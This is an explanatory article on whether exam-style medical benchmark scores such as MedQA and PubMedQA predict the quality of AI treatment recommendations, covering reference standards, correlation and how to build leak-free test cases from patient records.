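# Whether medical question-answering scores predict the quality of treatment recommendations on real patient records

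## Exam-style medical questions and treatment recommendations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer medical questions. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's benchmark accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Three common medical benchmarks are PubMedQA, whose questions come from research papers, and MedQA and MedMCQA, whose questions come from medical exams. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) compared four public leaderboards for medical models and found PubMedQA on all four and the two exam sets on three.

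A treatment recommendation is a model's advice on what to do next for one patient, given what the doctors knew at that moment. It might be an operation, a drug, another scan before anyone decides, or no treatment at all. A series of these decisions makes up the patient's care path, the sequence of tests, treatments and follow-up. A model's benchmark accuracy is easy to look up, but measuring the quality of its advice takes patient records and a lot of clinicians' time. Whether benchmark accuracy can substitute for that measurement is an empirical question, and a somewhat ambiguous one, because "the score predicts the advice" has at least three meanings.

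### How the question sets are built

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) makes test questions from the titles of biomedical papers that are phrased as questions. The model reads the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. The missing conclusion determines the correct answer. PubMed, a search engine for biomedical literature, lists about 760,000 papers with question titles, and about 120,000 of them have an abstract with separate headings for methods, results and so on.

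Two candidates for a medical degree labelled the questions. They first discarded titles that could not be answered with yes, no or maybe, about half of the 2,173 they looked at. For each remaining title, one read the whole abstract, including the conclusion, and the other read only the text a model would be given. When their labels differed, they discussed the item and dropped it if they still could not agree. This gave 1,000 labelled questions, of which 500 form the test. Of the 1,000, 55.2% are labelled yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe.

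One PubMedQA question is a paper's title, "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The abstract describes 221 heart-surgery patients at one hospital. After the operation, 16% of those who took statins developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 33% of those who did not (p = 0.005). The label is "yes" because, under the labelling rules, a significant difference between the groups makes the answer "yes" and the lack of one makes it "no". "Maybe" covers papers where the answer depends on conditions, or where the title names several treatments and only some of them work. The label records what one paper found, so the correct answer on PubMedQA would still be "yes" if a larger trial later found no benefit from statins.

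A program that answers yes every time scores 55.2% on the test. The annotator who could not see the conclusions scored 78.0%, and the one who could see them scored 90.4%. The best model of 2019 scored 68.1%. People often quote the 78.0% as "human performance", but it deserves some suspicion because it comes from one person, who also helped set the final labels and so was automatically right whenever the two annotators agreed. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues call it a lower bound, since a group would probably do better. A model that scores 80% has done slightly better than one medical student at inferring an abstract's conclusion from the rest of the abstract.

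MedQA is closer to clinical practice. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected real and practice questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Most researchers use the US part, which has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Of 100 US questions the team sampled, 98 described a patient. In a typical one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. The examinee reads his sexual history, temperature and urine results, then picks the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. The paper gives no human baseline because examinees' scores range from near-perfect to failing. The best method in 2020 scored 36.7%.

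*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India and from mock versions of those exams. The questions are shorter, about 13 words on average. Each again has four options, and the test set has 6,150 questions. Top candidates in the exams average about 90%, while the best model in 2022 scored 47%. Some of the questions concern treatment. In a sample of the answers, 22% were drug names.

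### A question about liver cancer and a patient with liver cancer

The table shows an invented item in the PubMedQA format next to an invented patient. Chemoembolisation means injecting a cancer drug into the artery that feeds a tumour and then blocking the artery. Ablation means destroying the tumour with heat delivered through a needle.

| | PubMedQA-style item | Decision about one patient |
|---|---|---|
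| Material | An abstract on 184 patients with a single liver tumour of 3 to 5 cm. Half had chemoembolisation alone and half had ablation as well. Three-year survival was 54% and 71% (p = 0.02). | Four years of letters, blood results, nursing notes and scan reports for a man of 66 with cirrhosis (a scarred liver) and a new 4 cm liver tumour. |
| Question | Does adding ablation to chemoembolisation prolong survival? | What should happen next? |
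| Permitted answers | Yes, no or maybe | Anything |
| Correct answer | Yes, because the paper's authors concluded so | The record has no answer key |

A model that answers yes in the left-hand column has read a comparison of two groups correctly. The doctor in the right-hand column has to do several things that the item leaves out:

- Find the relevant facts. The man's bilirubin, a blood marker of liver function, has doubled in two months, and a nurse has noted a swollen abdomen. Together they suggest that his liver is failing, but the letter announcing the tumour mentions neither.
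- Notice what is missing. The scan report does not describe the portal vein, and a blocked portal vein can make chemoembolisation dangerous. Nobody has written down whether he still drinks, which any transplant team will ask.
- Propose options that nobody has listed. A transplant would treat both the tumour and the cirrhosis, and the question in the abstract gives no hint of it. Drug treatment, radiotherapy and care aimed only at comfort are possible too.
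- Weigh this patient's limits. He takes a blood thinner, so a needle in the liver carries extra risk. He lives alone, three hours from the hospital, and has told his family doctor that he will not accept a long admission.
- Plan the follow-up: when to scan again, which blood result should stop the treatment, and what to do if the tumour grows in the meantime.

The abstract's "yes" may be true but of little use to a man with a failing liver, who probably would not have qualified for either group.

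MedQA comes somewhat closer to real treatment decisions. Its treatment questions require working out the diagnosis and then choosing a treatment, and Jin, Pan and colleagues found that the search-based methods of 2020 did poorly on them. But an exam writer has already selected the relevant findings, left out irrelevant notes, and put the right treatment among the options. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that exam-style questions often lack context a clinician would need, while real decisions rest on incomplete and changing evidence. They found that models were markedly less accurate on MR-Bench, a test they built from hospital data, than on exams.

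Exam scores are still relevant. A model that cannot interpret a survival comparison, or has never learned what a swollen abdomen means in cirrhosis, will do badly on both exam questions and treatment recommendations. Some link between the two seems likely for this reason alone, but how strong it is and how it can be used remain open questions.

### Scores in 2026

The top models have almost no room left to improve on MedQA. In April 2026, the *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed o1 at 96.52%, GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.37%. The gap between first and third place is about two of the 1,273 questions, and o1 dates from 2024. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a November comparison of fourteen models, the best score was 94.7%. Ten of the fourteen, including the small open model Qwen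 3.5 9B, beat the 86.1% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 60.2% in 2022.

A score of 100% on MedQA is probably out of reach, because some questions depend on a photograph, a heart tracing or a study summary that the dataset does not contain. A practising physician found these questions while reviewing samples from several medical benchmarks for *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026).

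PubMedQA scores have barely risen since 2023. The best 2026 score in *From Small to Large* is 81.6%, against 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023, a difference of two questions out of 500. A fresh sample of 500 similar questions could easily shift any model's score by three points, so PubMedQA cannot be used to distinguish the leading models. *From Small to Large* treats only MedQA as saturated, which would mean PubMedQA is a hard test that models have yet to master. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) puts both benchmarks near their ceilings, which fits the evidence better. Even the annotator who could see the conclusion matched the final label only 90.4% of the time, so part of the remaining gap looks like disagreement over labels. Warner and colleagues also found that letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer improved their results on all but two benchmarks,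 one of which was PubMedQA.

Models have more room to improve on MedMCQA. The best score in *From Small to Large* is 10.1 points higher than that of the strongest model of 2023, but it is still below expert performance.

MedQA and MedMCQA still separate models when weaker ones are included. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, from ones small enough for a laptop up to commercial systems, on Medmarks, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. The mean score was 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. (The MedMCQA mean is based on 4,180 questions, close to the size of that dataset's development set and well below the 6,150 in its test set, so it may not be comparable with scores from other sources.) On MedXpertQA, a harder exam with specialist questions and about ten options each, the Medmarks mean was only 24%. *Sage-Med* (2026) reports that the recent GPT-6.2 Sol scored 61% on the text version of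 MedXpertQA and 92% on Medbullets, a set in the style of the later US licensing exams. A harder exam again shows differences among the best models, but its questions still come with the facts already selected and the answer options listed.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that benchmark accuracy predicts good treatment advice can mean three things. It can mean that a model scoring above some mark, say 95%, gives advice good enough to use, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to switch a system on. It can mean that the higher-scoring of two models usually gives the better advice, which is enough for a buyer who has already decided to use a model and wants to pick one. Or it can mean that training a model to score higher also improves its advice. Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't rule out another.

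Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, score 95% and 85% on an exam benchmark. A panel of doctors then reviews the advice each gives on 200 real patient records, and finds Alder's acceptable in 58% of cases and Birch's in 41%. The exam scores are 37 and 44 points higher than these rates, so they are a poor guide to how often each model's advice is acceptable, but they still rank the two models correctly.

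If the panel's results were instead 84% for Alder and 88% for Birch, the drop from the exam scores would almost vanish, and Birch would have no drop, but anyone who chose by exam score would still pick the worse adviser. A study therefore has to measure the size of the drop and the accuracy of the ranking separately. Results like the one on MR-Bench, where models do much worse on hospital data than on exams, are strong evidence against the guarantee. They don't show whether exam scores rank the models correctly unless someone also checks whether the models kept their order.

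The training claim is harder to establish than the other two, because exam scores can rank models correctly by the quality of their advice even if the claim is false. Larger models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything. If size improves both exam scores and advice, the two will rise together across a group of models even if neither affects the other. If a developer instead raises one model's score by training it on thousands of practice questions, its advice may not improve.

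Medmarks includes a model whose medical training improved its results on open-ended tasks but slightly lowered them on exam-style ones. Warner and colleagues split their benchmarks into tasks with a checkable answer, mostly multiple-choice, and open-ended tasks that other language models grade. They summarise each model by its win rate, roughly the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins. Baichuan-M3, a medical model built from the general model Qwen3 235B, had a slightly lower win rate than Qwen3 on the checkable tasks (0.598 to 0.603) but a much higher one on the open-ended tasks (0.568 to 0.516). The exam-style results alone would not have shown this gain. The open-ended tasks are not treatment decisions on patient records, so this example only illustrates that the two kinds of result can differ.

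### Correlation, and testing a test

To check the ranking claim across many models, researchers use a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relationship. A correlation near 1 means that models with high scores on one measurement tend to have high scores on the other, and a correlation near -1 means that they tend to have low scores on the other. A correlation near 0 means that there is little or no straight-line relationship, though the measurements may still be related in some other way. Subtracting 40 points from every model's result on patient records would not change the correlation, so scores can be much lower on patient records than on exam questions even when the correlation is high.

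A rank correlation uses only the order. The usual version, Spearman's, starts by ranking the models on each measure. For each model one takes the difference *d* between its two ranks and squares it, and then adds up the squares. With *n* models and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give -1. With two models, like Alder and Birch, these are the only possible values, and chance alone gives 1 half the time.

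Twelve models in Medmarks have win rates on both the checkable and the open-ended tasks, enough for a worked example. GPT-5.1 came second on both lists, so its *d* is 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks and eighth on the open-ended ones, so its *d* is 7, which is 49 when squared. The squares for all twelve models add up to 130, and the formula gives 1 − 780/1716, or about 0.55. The two lists broadly agree, but with many exceptions. If Gemini is left out and the other eleven are re-ranked, the figure rises to 0.71. With so few models, one unusual case can change the result considerably. The same caution applies to published figures such as the correlation of 0.59 that Kim and Yoon (2025) report between benchmark scores and clinical performance.

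Psychologists and educators have long validated tests against a criterion, meaning the thing the test is supposed to stand in for. For example, a university that selects students by an entrance exam can compare their exam scores with their course grades a year later. If the two hardly correlate, the exam is a poor way to choose students, however carefully its questions were written. For medical models, the benchmark is the test and the quality of treatment recommendations is the criterion.

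Treatment recommendations have no official grade. For example, a model might recommend a transplant assessment for a man with a liver tumour. His doctors gave him chemoembolisation, a guideline favours transplant, three specialists disagree with one another, and he died seven months later. Whether the model's recommendation counts as right depends on which of these it is judged against.

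## Choosing what a recommendation is judged against

The reference standard for a recommendation can be the doctor's written plan, the treatment the patient received, a guideline, an expert panel's opinion, or what happened to the patient afterwards.

An invented patient, a woman of 58, has a 7 cm liver tumour. Her cancer is advanced because the tumour has grown into one branch of the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, but her liver still works well. The guideline her hospital follows advises systemic drugs, which act throughout the body. Her doctors instead treated the tumour locally, with chemoembolisation and then radiotherapy, and she lived 30 months. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for local treatment among Korean doctors whose patients had advanced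 tumours but livers that still worked well. In this example, the two invented models from the previous section disagree: Alder recommends the drugs, and Birch recommends what her doctors did.

### The wording of the doctor's plan

The cheapest method is to let a program count how many words the model's text shares with the doctor's. Suppose her doctors wrote: "Chemoembolisation in two sessions, then radiotherapy to the portal vein. Scan in eight weeks." Alder writes: "Start atezolizumab and bevacizumab. Scan in eight weeks." Birch writes: "TACE twice, followed by irradiation of the thrombus; repeat imaging at two months." (TACE is the usual abbreviation for chemoembolisation, and the thrombus is the part of the tumour inside the vein.)

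Alder's text contains four of the doctors' 14 words, while Birch's contains only "two" and "the". Alder's text also contains three of the doctors' 13 pairs of neighbouring words, and Birch's contains none. Alder scores higher on both measures, even though it recommends a different treatment from the doctors, because its wording for the follow-up scan happens to match theirs.

The two counts are simple versions of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, metrics developed for judging summaries. BLEU-4, which comes from machine translation, makes the reverse comparison by measuring how many of the model's runs of one to four words also occur in the doctor's text.

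*Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) relied largely on these metrics. The study took the records of 20,619 diabetes outpatients at a hospital in Chengdu, China, and used 80% of them to fine-tune three small open models (train them further on this one task). Each model received a short description of the patient and had to produce the tests, drugs and advice that the doctor had ordered. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the best model, GLM4-9B, from 50.84 to 67.93 on BLEU-4 and from 5.71 to 27.34 on ROUGE-2, both out of 100.

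The starting figures are hard to reconcile. BLEU-4 depends on matching runs of up to four words, so a model that shares so few word pairs with the doctors can hardly score 50 on it. Perhaps one metric counted Chinese characters and the other counted words. These BLEU scores cannot safely be compared with those of other studies.

Five endocrinologists also rated 300 recommendations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. They much preferred the fine-tuned versions, so the overlap metrics did pick up the large improvement. They were less helpful for choosing among the fine-tuned models:

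| Fine-tuned model | BLEU-4 | Medication accuracy | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 67.93 | 4.48 | 4.66 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.87 | 4.26 | 3.80 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.61 | 4.68 | 4.40 | 4.60 |

Llama had the lowest overlap but the highest rating for medication accuracy. The doctors rated it above Qwen on five of their six scales, although most of the gaps were small. At least one doctor considered 32 of the 300 recommendations potentially risky, and overlap scores don't measure that risk.

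In one of the study's examples, a 68-year-old man with diabetes and high blood lipids came for a routine visit, and his doctor prescribed 11 units of insulin a day, a diabetes tablet and a statin. The fine-tuned GLM4-9B reproduced the insulin dose and the tablet exactly but left out the statin, the only drug for his lipids. This is a serious omission, but it lowers the score only slightly, and the answer still scores well because of the long match on the insulin. The description given to the model also contains no glucose reading, weight or current prescription from which anyone could have worked out the dose of 11 units. The model may have seen an earlier visit by the same man, or 11 units may be a common dose at that clinic.

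### The treatment the patient received

Concordance measures whether the model and the doctors chose the same treatment, regardless of wording. Someone has to decide whether "the same" means the same dose or only the same type of drug, but the record already contains the doctors' choice, so no one has to write a separate answer key. By this standard, Birch is right and Alder is wrong.

Concordance reasonably measures how often a model would surprise the doctors who work with it, but using it to measure quality assumes that those doctors were always right. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) describes the treatment a patient received as a problematic ground truth, because real decisions also depend on patients' preferences, the drugs available, hospital protocols and the doctor's experience. If the woman's doctors chose local treatment only because her insurer would not pay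 for the drugs, Birch still gets the point for matching their choice.

A model can also score well by always recommending the most common treatment. If 60% of the patients in a dataset had chemoembolisation, a model that recommends it to everyone reaches 60% concordance without using their records. Evaluators should therefore report this baseline next to the model's score. Concordance also counts a recommendation as wrong if it differs from the doctors' choice because of something they missed.

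Comparing a model's recommendations with doctors' decisions is circular when the doctors have already seen the model's advice. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians picked a diagnosis from an AI system's list in 84.2% of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The clinicians had access to that list, so some of the agreement may be due to the system's influence. The same can happen with treatments, and as more hospitals use such systems, their newer records will become less suitable as an independent standard.

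### A guideline

Judging the recommendations against a Western guideline reverses the verdict and makes Alder right. According to the 2026 review *Management of Hepatocellular Carcinoma with Advanced Portal Vein Tumor Thrombus*, major Western guidelines generally start with systemic drugs for patients like her, while Asian ones more often include surgery and local treatment. The review presents these as differences in practice and in how the evidence is interpreted, without proof that either strategy is superior. An evaluator could raise Birch's score just by switching to an Asian guideline, which is a good reason to choose the guideline and its edition before running any model.

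Applying this standard in CancerGUIDE took an average of 46.5 minutes per patient, or about $390 at $500 an hour. Thirteen oncologists read the records of 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer. The records averaged about 55,000 characters each. The oncologists traced each patient's path to a final treatment through the US guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which is laid out as a decision tree.

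The best models, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and o3, matched the oncologist's final treatment in 36.4% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, matched it in 11.2%. The natural comparison is with a second oncologist, but Unell and colleagues had only 11 cases marked by two oncologists. The two agreed on 7 of them (63.6%), and with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. The models probably do worse than a second oncologist would, but we can't tell by how much.

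The labels can also differ from what the guideline advises. CancerGUIDE instructed the oncologists to record the path that the patient's care had actually followed, and to mark it as non-compliant if it departed from the guideline. They gave the recommended next step only where care had not yet reached a final treatment. Under these rules, the liver patient's label would be her local treatment plus a mark for non-compliance, and Alder would apparently fail for giving the guideline's answer. Failing to tell compliant care from non-compliant care was one of the models' main errors. CancerGUIDE therefore tests a model's ability to audit past care at least as much as its ability to recommend treatment.

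Because expert labels are expensive, Unell and colleagues also looked for a substitute. They ran each model ten times on every record and treated its most frequent answer as correct if the answers were consistent enough. They counted the other records as failures. The resulting scores largely measure how consistent each model's answers are, yet they had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the scores based on the oncologists' labels. This is encouraging, but three of the eight entries are GPT-5 at different settings. Seven of the eight also scored within seven points of one another on the expert labels, each with a standard error of about four points, so part of the ranking that the substitute reproduced may be due to chance. For DeepSeek-R1, consistency had almost no relation to accuracy.

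Even a perfect measure of guideline adherence would give a model credit for applying a rule to a patient whom the rule does not fit. The review *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* notes that following the guideline in lung cancer does not necessarily make a decision appropriate for the individual. These errors will tend to be more common among the patients for whom doctors most often depart from the guideline, so an evaluator should report results for those patients separately.

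### An expert panel

A panel can consider the individual patient and recognise good advice that nobody followed. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommentations*, used a panel to judge recommendations from real visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. A program from K Health then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor sees the patient by video. The program combines older machine-learning models with rules, so the results are little evidence about language models, but the same method can be used to evaluate them.

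The study covered 461 visits in the summer of 2024. The program and the doctor agreed on everything in 56.8% of them. Four experienced physicians then reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreements, with at least two of them on each case. They rated both sets of decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. After weighting the sample to represent all 461 visits, Zeltzer and colleagues found:

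| | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

If the program had been scored on concordance with the doctor, all 199 disagreements would have counted as its errors. But the panel preferred the program's advice nearly twice as often as the doctor's.

There are several reasons to think that this comparison favors the program. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. The reviewers could tell which advice came from the program because the two formats differed. The study included only symptoms on which the program had done well before, and it left out 133 visits in which the program's confidence was too low for it to give full advice. The scale also defined "optimal" partly as following guidelines, which helps a program with guideline rules built into it. The doctors,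 however, had the advantage of having spoken to the patient, and they did better when the patient's story changed during the call. The difference in potentially harmful advice is small enough to be due to chance.

Reviewing took about 20 minutes per case, or 228 hours for all 684 individual reviews if each reviewer needed that long. In 114 of the 199 disagreements, the first two reviewers differed enough to need a third. The final scores agreed well (a kappa of 0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but the reviewers had discussed the difficult cases first. A future study could publish the scores from before the discussion as well, and have someone rewrite all the advice in one format to hide its source.

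Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. For *The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025), 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria each discussed the same five patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue. The specialists within each centre rated their own consensus at 9.5 out of 10 on average, but a median of only 33.3% of centres supported the most popular recommendation for a case. Some of the disagreement was about details, and grouping similar plans raised the figure to 47.6%. Still, a researcher who had asked only one centre would have got a confident answer key that most of the other centres would have disputed.

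Suppose the liver patient's panel has five specialists from different hospitals. Two choose the drugs, two choose chemoembolisation with radiotherapy, and one would operate. If the panel had to produce a majority, one specialist's change of mind would decide whether Alder or Birch was marked wrong. It is better to keep the split and accept both models' answers. Her case then can't separate the two models, but it can still catch a model that recommends no treatment. NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful medical advice, also relies on expert ratings.

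### What happened to the patient

The recorded outcome, 30 months of survival, is a fact rather than an opinion, but it can't show whether local treatment was the better choice. That depends on how long she would have lived on the drugs, which isn't in any record. It could be 15 months or 50, and her record would be the same.

Her 30 months of survival prove little, because many patients live that long on drugs alone. In CheckMate 9DW, a trial in patients with liver cancer that surgeons could not remove, one group received two immunotherapy drugs and the other received an older drug. The review *Combination of PD-1/PD-L1 and CTLA-4 inhibitors in the treatment of cancer* reports survival of 49% at 24 months and 38% at 36 months on immunotherapy, against 39% and 24% on the older drugs. At 30 months, therefore, between 38% and 49% of the immunotherapy group were alive, as were between 24% and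 39% of the other group. Since her liver was in good condition, she might have done better than the average trial patient on either treatment.

Adding more patients does not by itself solve the problem. If doctors tend to give local treatment to patients with healthier livers, the patients who get it will live longer on average even if it adds nothing. This bias, called confounding by indication, would make Birch look good for recommending whatever healthier patients tend to get. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from past records how groups of patients would have fared under a different rule for choosing treatment, but it can't determine what would have happened to this one woman.

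Dates of death are easy to collect, but researchers have to wait for them, and the available drugs may change in the meantime. Survival is only one outcome. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) also lists symptoms, side effects, daily functioning and quality of life, and a patient may well give up some months of life for improvements in these.

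For these reasons, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, an article on AI in kidney medicine, uses outcomes only as confirmation. It argues that if a system improves the process of care, the lack of a short-term difference in outcomes should not count as failure. That is fair for a small or brief study, but if a large, long study finds no benefit, the process measures were probably tracking the wrong things.

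### The steps as well as the answer

Each standard so far judges a single answer, but some newer systems are agents, which order tests, look things up and change course as results arrive. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2026) argues that evaluators should score the whole sequence of decisions. It proposes measuring whether each action was sensible at that point, whether the agent avoided unsafe steps, and whether it avoided unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

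Two agents might both recommend atezolizumab with bevacizumab for the liver patient. Bevacizumab can cause bleeding, and liver disease can produce fragile, swollen veins in the gullet, so one agent first asks for an endoscopy to look for them. The other recommends the drugs without this check and orders an unnecessary second MRI. If judged only on their final answers, the two would score equally, even though only the first gave safe advice.

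Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would also replace the single correct answer with an acceptable range of practice, drawn from expert consensus, guidelines, simulated patients and, where suitable, the care that real patients received. Their article argues for this method but does not test it. The main difficulty is setting a range narrow enough to exclude poor recommendations but wide enough to allow more than one acceptable answer.

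As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose a minimum standard of safety. Clinicians give each recommendation 0 to 2 points in each of six areas, such as the use of evidence and the patient's preferences, but a recommendation that is unsafe or relies on invented evidence fails whatever its total. They would keep the single answer key for tasks with a stable answer, such as working out a cancer's stage. Some of them work for Baichuan, which developed one of the medical models in Medmarks, and so have an interest in how such models are scored. The safety minimum is still a good idea, because a few dangerous recommendations can go unnoticed in an average over many cases.

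The right standard depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Purpose | Standard | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Check that fine-tuning has taught a model the format of a plan | Text overlap | Make no claim about quality |
| Estimate how often a model will disagree with a hospital's doctors | Concordance | Use decisions by doctors who had not seen its advice |
| Check that a model follows a protocol | The guideline in force on the date of the decision | Have two experts label enough cases to measure their agreement |
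| Compare the quality of several models' advice | A panel from several hospitals | Hide the source and accept more than one answer |
| Find dangerous advice | A panel that rates harm | Report harmful cases separately from the average |
| Assess an agent that orders tests and treatments | A panel that scores each step, including safety and use of resources | Agree on the acceptable range beforehand |
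| Find out whether patients do better | Outcomes, from a randomised trial if possible | With past records, estimate what the other treatment would have done |

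## Building test cases from patient records

After choosing a standard, an evaluator has to turn each patient's record into a question that a model can answer. A usable case includes all the information the doctors had when they chose a treatment, but leaves out their decision and everything recorded afterwards. For the woman with the 7 cm liver tumour, that means excluding the 30 months of records after her treatment began.

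### The moment of decision

The first step is to establish the day and hour of the decision. For the liver patient, that is the meeting where her doctors chose chemoembolisation. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used the time when a doctor wrote the patient's admission note, and accepted only earlier notes as evidence.

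The usual mistake is to treat a whole hospital stay as one case, ignoring when each record was made. A model can then lose marks for a sensible answer to a question that arose later in the stay. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One patient had an inflamed gallbladder, which surgeons removed. The case included a CT report from the day after the operation that described a collection of blood. The agent diagnosed internal bleeding, but the answer key said gallbladder inflammation. This was counted as one of the agent's only four high-confidence errors, although the error was in how the case was built.

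The second step is to keep only what the doctors could have read when they made the decision. Filtering by test date isn't enough, because a radiologist may not sign the report on a Monday scan until Wednesday, too late for a decision on Tuesday. Filtering by admission number can lose results that the doctors did have. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built 2,400 cases of abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV and found many blood results and scan reports that weren't linked to any admission. These often came from the hours just before admission, so the team also included unlinked results from the preceding day.

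They kept only the first value of each blood test, so that the results would describe the patient before treatment. That suits a test of diagnosis, but it removes the trends that treatment decisions often depend on. For the man with cirrhosis in the first section, whose bilirubin had doubled in two months, the test case would include only the lower value.

An evaluator can check whether a patient record includes later information that gives away the answer by removing one type of document at a time and rerunning the model. When Bao and colleagues removed the CT reports, accuracy fell by 24.4 points among the patients who had one. Removing routine blood tests, vital signs or the physical examination changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. A doctor would expect roughly this pattern for these diseases. If accuracy instead fell sharply without the discharge checklist, the checklist would probably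 contain the answer.

### Text that gives the answer away

The third step is to remove the doctors' conclusions and any trace of their plan, because even notes written before the decision can reveal it. For example, a nurse may write "nil by mouth, TACE Thursday" the day before the meeting that makes the decision official.

Hager and colleagues kept only the "findings" part of each scan report, because the "impression" often contained the radiologist's diagnosis. They dropped patients whose history already named the disease, mostly transfers from other hospitals. They replaced any remaining mention of the main diagnosis with three underscores, which MIMIC-IV also uses to hide names and ages. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) reuses these cases and also withholds diagnosis fields and other revealing metadata from the model.

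The most common mistake in building a test of treatment recommendations is to delete only the name of the treatment from the record. Consent forms, anaesthetic assessments, drug charts and referral letters can all reveal the plan without naming it. A sign of this mistake is very high concordance between the model's recommendations and the doctors' decisions that disappears when the evaluator removes the doctors' free text.

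Including an expert's view in the input can raise a model's score substantially. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports results on 61 cases with and without that view. Adding it raised GPT-4o's score from about 57 to 92 and GPT-5's from about 75 to 96. A model that mostly repeats the expert would score very well on cases like these, but as the title indicates, it can also follow bad advice.

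A reasonable approach is to delete the assessment and plan from the doctor's notes but keep the history and examination, since the patient's history is usually recorded nowhere else. Running a sample of cases with and without the assessment and plan then shows how much the model depends on the doctors' opinion.

### Possible actions and missing results

The fourth step is to set the list of actions that a model may recommend. In a study of heart-valve patients from Berlin, the list had two entries. MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record, can choose from more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. A model can also answer in free text, but then someone has to match its words to actions. Hager and colleagues kept adding to a dictionary of synonyms for blood tests until every request was recognised.

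Evaluators often make the mistake of listing only the treatments that patients in the dataset received, which leaves out waiting, doing another test and giving no treatment. A sign of this mistake is that many answers fit none of the options. In the Berlin study, GPT-3.5 gave no usable choice in 54% of cases when it read the original reports. The researchers put "there is not enough information to decide" in the same category as nonsense, though it may sometimes have been the best answer.

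The fifth step is to decide how to handle a missing scan or value. The common mistake is to treat a blank as a normal result, which can be recognized when a recommendation cites a healthy kidney or a clear scan that nobody checked. To test the possible effect of false reassurance, Bao and colleagues replaced the decisive results with normal findings, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%.

A test case should distinguish a normal result from a test that was never done. Hager and colleagues told the model when a result didn't exist and asked it to choose something else. In MIRA, a second AI played the patient and shared only what the real notes contained. With either method, a model gets no credit for requesting a useful test that the doctors never ordered. The presence of a test is also a clue, because someone must have suspected something to order it. An evaluator should at least count how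 many of each model's requests are for results missing from the record.

### Choosing the patients and protecting their records

The sixth step is to sample patients without dropping the hard cases. Untidy records often belong to the patients with the most complicated illnesses, so selecting only complete, tidy records can exclude them. Hager and colleagues excluded anyone with two of the four diseases they studied, anyone whose discharge summary listed another diagnosis first, and anyone without blood tests or an abdominal scan. Patients in an over-filtered sample are younger, less ill or more uniformly treated than those at the clinic. Publishing the number of patients lost at each exclusion lets readers check for this problem.

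Hard cases can also drop out during scoring. Hager and colleagues scored treatment only after a correct diagnosis, as did Bao and colleagues. Llama 2 Chat, one of the 2024 models, correctly diagnosed 603 of the 808 appendicitis patients who had their appendix removed. It recommended the operation for 97.5% of those 603, which is about 588 patients, or 73% of the 808. The true figure for all 808 could be higher if the model sometimes recommended the operation despite a wrong diagnosis, but 97.5% is clearly too high to summarize its performance on the whole group.

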